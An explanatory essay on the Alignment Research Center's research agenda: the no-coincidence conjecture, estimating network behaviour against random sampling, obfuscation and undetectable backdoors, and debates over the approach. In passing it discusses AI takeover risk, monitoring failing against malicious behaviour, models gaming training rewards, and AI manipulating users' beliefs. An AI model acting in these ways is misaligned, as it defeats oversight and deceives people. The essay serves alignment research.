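Eric Neyman turned a version of this into a precise claim in the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025). It concerns reversible circuits, which take 3n bits to 3n bits and never send two inputs to the same output. Such a circuit C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives C and an advice string π, such that:

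- for every C with property P, some π of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π makes V accept.

Neyman suggests generating a random circuit with n² layers of n gates. Each gate takes three randomly assigned bits and applies a random one of the 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

Property P would be an outrageous coincidence in a random circuit. When n = 10, the circuit handles 30 bits. Ten of the input bits must be zero, which leaves 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If the circuit shuffles strings at random, each input has about a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such outputs. The chance of getting none is about (1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576, or roughly 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. For general n, it is about e^(−2ⁿ).

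Some circuits have the property for obvious reasons. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns a string ending in zeros into a string ending in ones. The conjecture is that every circuit with property P has some structure responsible for it, and that a short advice string can identify this structure.

V may be wrong about some circuits. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n. For n = 10, only 1,024 cases matter, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in 10 zeros. The circuit therefore has property P with probability about 37 per cent. V may be unable to distinguish the circuits that have the property from those that don't, so it may have to accept them all. The conjecture allows this because such circuits are a tiny share of random ones.

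If V had to reject every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most theorists doubt. This is because, for any formula in n variables, we can build a circuit that takes three blocks of n bits, treats the first as values for the variables, and flips every bit of the last block unless those values satisfy the formula. An input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros exactly when its first block satisfies the formula. The circuit has property P exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so V would accept short proofs of unsatisfiability.

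ARC first tried a conjecture about circuits that output 1 on every input. A verifier could check for this without any explanation by trying a few random inputs. Sampling is much less useful for property P, because a random circuit without the property passes almost every small set of tests.

The conjecture depends on the assumption that random reversible circuits rarely have property P. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, thinks this is very likely, but says that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the assumption were false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* shows that a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, together with another plausible assumption, implies arbitrarily strong versions.

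If the conjecture proved false, ARC might lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction, which makes the conjecture unusually informative for an alignment claim. But proving it would not establish the next link in the chain, because Neyman gives no reduction from explaining trained networks to verifying property P. The conjecture also concerns only whether explanations exist, not whether anyone can find them.

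### Matching random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has judged explanations by whether they help estimate a network's average output. The main reason to expect them to help is that a rare event may be a combination of more common ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The chance of all three is 1 in 10¹⁸, so sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find one catastrophe. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately with about a million runs, or about three million in total, and multiply the results.

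The estimate is reliable only if the conditions really are independent. If the third condition always holds when the first two do, the true probability is 1 in 10¹², a million times the estimate.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that understanding a network's structure is always at least as good as sampling. In Neyman's main version, every type of network has an estimator, and every particular network has an explanation at most proportional to its own size. Given the explanation and a tolerance ε, the estimator must meet three requirements:

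1. It takes at most about as long as running the network 1/ε² times.
2. Its average squared error is no more than that of an estimate from 1/ε² random samples.
3. It is "mechanistic", meaning that it works from the network's structure and never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones it has seen.

With ε = 0.01, for example, the estimator competes with 10,000 random samples.

The third requirement has no formal definition. Suppose a simple analysis of a network suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 inputs. A sampler would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation would count only those 100 outputs and divide by the number of possible inputs, giving an average very close to 0. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects a short explanation to exist, and the estimator needs that explanation to get the average right.

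An estimator that uses a circuit's structure can do better than sampling. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits, but only the first ten affect its output, and it outputs 1 on 502 of their 1,024 combinations, or about 49 per cent. Random sampling would take about 10,000 runs to distinguish that from an even split. Given an explanation that identifies the ten relevant bits, an estimator can check all 1,024 combinations and get the exact answer.

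An explanation could simply contain the answer. To prevent this, Neyman gives the network an extra random input that varies the question, and measures the estimator's average error over those questions. An explanation is too short to list the answers to all of them. Mount's rule for reductions serves the same purpose by preventing a translator from solving the hard part of the problem itself.

One link in this part of the agenda is a genuine reduction, unlike the arrows in ARC's diagram. Neyman shows that an estimator for a universal Turing machine, which can run any program, would give estimators for every other type of network. We write the network as a program for the universal machine, which adds only a fixed amount to its length, and apply the universal estimator to that program. The universal case is therefore complete for the matching sampling principle, in roughly the way that satisfiability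 is complete for NP. A full solution would have to handle the universal case, but the reduction doesn't provide a way to find one.

So far ARC has solved some cases in which the networks have random weights. Its method tracks averages, variances and more complicated correlations from one layer to the next. By 2026 the method was more efficient than sampling for multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of neural network. ARC has similar methods for estimating how often random formulas are true and for estimating the permanents of random matrices of 1s and −1s. It has also launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

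Trained networks are harder because training creates structure. ARC has partial results for networks with one wide hidden layer in which only the final weights are trained. It can't yet fully explain even the tiny trained networks in its AlgZoo collection, including one with 432 parameters.

### What obfuscation would hide

Cryptography has changed where ARC expects to find explanations. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which they can use to build much of modern cryptography, is possible. If they are right, an adversary could scramble a network so that no efficient analysis of the finished weights would reveal certain facts about how it works.

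Winer describes iO as hiding everything about a program except its input-output behaviour. This is stronger than the actual definition of iO, and Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no method can hide that much for every program. But the weaker definition is still enough to support the worry, because Christiano and colleagues' theorem about undetectable backdoors assumes only iO and one-way functions.

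The no-coincidence conjecture could still be true. An obfuscated program has a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the random choices the obfuscator made. Anyone given these could rerun the obfuscator and check that the result matched, but nobody could efficiently work them out from the obfuscated program alone.

ARC therefore plans to watch the network during training. Each time training adds structure, a second program would record it in the explanation. Neyman's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires this program to take at most about as long as training. If it took as long, the cost of building a model would double, which Neyman considers a small expense for avoiding catastrophe.

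ARC already hoped to build explanations alongside training, but indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) makes this a requirement for any method meant to work in the worst case. iO doesn't show that ordinary training hides a network's structure, since training isn't designed to obfuscate anything. Researchers who accept the risk that training hides structure anyway can still study finished models.

Matolcsi (2025), in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, describes a practical problem with this requirement. If a company wanted help with a new model built on one it had trained years earlier, ARC might have to ask the company to start over, because ARC couldn't have watched the original training.

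### Turning worst cases into average ones

ARC's methods work for typical networks with random weights, but a trained network is far from typical. Winer hopes to treat an unusual set of weights as a typical example from a more structured distribution. For example, AlphaZero, an AI that learned board games by playing against itself, has complicated weights, but in principle they are all determined by a random seed and a short program that specifies the games and the learning method.

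*Competing with sampling* outlines one way to use this idea:

1. Build an estimator that works without any explanation for every network that has no shorter description from which a computer could quickly rebuild it.
2. For any other network, let the explanation be its shortest such description.
3. Check that this description produces the network, then run the first estimator on the description.

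The hope is that an estimator that works for most random weights will also work for all weights that can't be compressed. Half of the argument is easy. Suppose 1,000 bits determine a network's weights, and an estimator fails on only one in every 2⁵⁰ settings of those bits. There are then 2⁹⁵⁰ failures, so 950 bits are enough to identify each one. Every setting on which the estimator fails can therefore be compressed by about 50 bits, not counting the short program that lists the failures.

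But to recover the weights from that description, a computer might have to test the estimator on all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ settings. ARC needs a description that a computer can expand in time proportional to the network's size, and the easy argument doesn't provide one.

Lipton's method for the permanent turned any matrix into a few random ones and combined the answers with a simple formula. ARC has no such formula, and Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of turning structure into advice. Winer says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

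### Christiano's case for the bet

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026 and explained why in *Returning to ARC*. He sees a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He means that nobody could use these methods to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over.

He thinks the existing methods are likely to fail together. Many are meant to influence how a model generalizes from its training, but very capable models might learn to pursue whatever is rewarded in training, however developers set that training up. Monitoring might fail once people can't recognize malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. Detecting misalignment helps only if people can do something about it.

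One reader objected that existing methods don't align even today's models, so it makes no sense to ask whether they will keep working. Christiano agreed that present models aren't aligned, but thought they were unlikely to take over and that developers could push existing methods much further. He added that AI might still take over in the other 70 to 80 per cent of cases, because developers might use adequate methods badly.

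ARC's approach is meant as a backup, and it rests on two premises. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. Christiano thinks this is very likely, because people have almost always eventually explained surprising experimental results in mathematics and physics. The second is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. He considers this much riskier and gives it less than an even chance.

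The history of mathematics gives only limited support to the second premise. Mathematicians have mostly explained patterns that people found by hand, whereas training finds far more complex ones. People may also have chosen which patterns to study partly because those patterns seemed explainable.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If ARC's success were independent of whether existing methods break down, there would be a 2 to 3 per cent chance that ARC succeeds and its work is needed as a backup. Including other benefits, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from 20 to 19.6 per cent. He also thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

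Christiano expects better AI systems to help with the research, but not enough to make it pointless to start now. If existing methods broke down, people would probably have months or years to find a replacement, and immediate threats would take up much of their attention. AI systems might produce conceptual work that merely looks good, and people might not understand an unfamiliar solution quickly enough to trust it.

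Critics of delegating alignment research to AI raise this same worry about fuzzy tasks. Part of ARC's agenda is better suited to delegation, because researchers can test an estimator against sampling or prove a bound on its error. ARC is hiring someone to automate its work as quickly as possible. But people still have to judge whether an estimator is mechanistic and whether success would make AI safer.

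### Objections to the foundation

A commenter on ARC's overview thought heuristic explanations were worth studying but doubted they belonged at the root of the diagram. The commenter compared ARC to Stephen Wolfram, who hopes to derive all of physics from simple rules for updating cells on a grid. In the commenter's view, anyone can draw arrows from a favourite idea to everything else, and ARC had offered little more than "vague associative arguments" for its own. The commenter expected better theories to come from moving back and forth between mathematics and real networks.

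ARC accepted much of this in its reply. It defended searching for a mathematical account of explanations, partly because more informal interpretability research had produced few practical gains over simpler methods. But it was less committed to basing explanations on assumptions of independence, and admitted that it had spent too long on specific formal properties that explanations ought to have.

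David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, puts the chance that the ambitious agenda will work at about zero. He concedes that this may sound overconfident, and adds that if he thought the chance were any higher, the stakes would have obliged him to stay. His greatest concern is that some facts have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and no analysis of its weights could recover the history behind that. But if ARC accepts such facts without explanation, it might also accept "the model behaves well when asked" without explanation, which would defeat the agenda's purpose.

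Another of his examples is a model that encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A program rewarded for good explanations might rediscover Newton's theory instead of finding the facts relevant to deception.

In a 2026 reply, ARC gave a clearer answer than it had when Matolcsi left. It now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to accept brute facts only about the outside data. In 2025 it might have treated the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. Now it wants to calculate how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning against a given opponent, more accurately than by playing many games. The explanation would be about as large as the network, and the estimator's running time would deal with unimportant details, so nobody would have to choose in advance what to explain.

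ARC would prefer to use simple facts about the outside data. "Obama follows Barack" takes few bits to state, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Winer adds that learning about the data from samples is safer than learning about the model that way, because training might have shaped the model to fool people, and no such pressure shaped nature. Separating facts about the data from facts about the model is still an unsolved problem, and the new answer makes the rest of the agenda more ambitious.

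Matolcsi also points to the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample to the idea that every surprising truth has a simple explanation. The conjecture is that, for every size divisible by four, there is a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to the view that the conjecture either is false or has a simple explanation that everyone has missed.

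### What to align to

Even a perfect estimator of catastrophes requires a definition of catastrophe. Winer says ARC's plan requires four things: estimators that cover a wide range of networks, a way to turn structure into explanations, a way to handle real-world data, and something to align to. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which was central in the 2024 overview, is now optional.

The fourth ingredient would be a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function could be far too slow to run, since ARC hopes to estimate its output without running it. Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. He favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's later judgement.

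That raises the diamond problem again. An AI could earn a high score by making the world better or by influencing the user to think it was better. Winer thinks anomaly detection might help distinguish the two, so this ingredient, which he lists as optional, may be necessary.

A commenter on Christiano's essay generalized the objection. Whether an employee followed a manager's wishes depends on what the manager meant, what the manager had misunderstood, and how the employee's actions affected other people. Even a complete account of the employee's brain would not settle all of that. Similarly, a full explanation of a network would let us predict what it does but would not determine which of its actions count as failures. Christiano acknowledges that this still has to be worked out, but expects finding explanations at all to be the main bottleneck.
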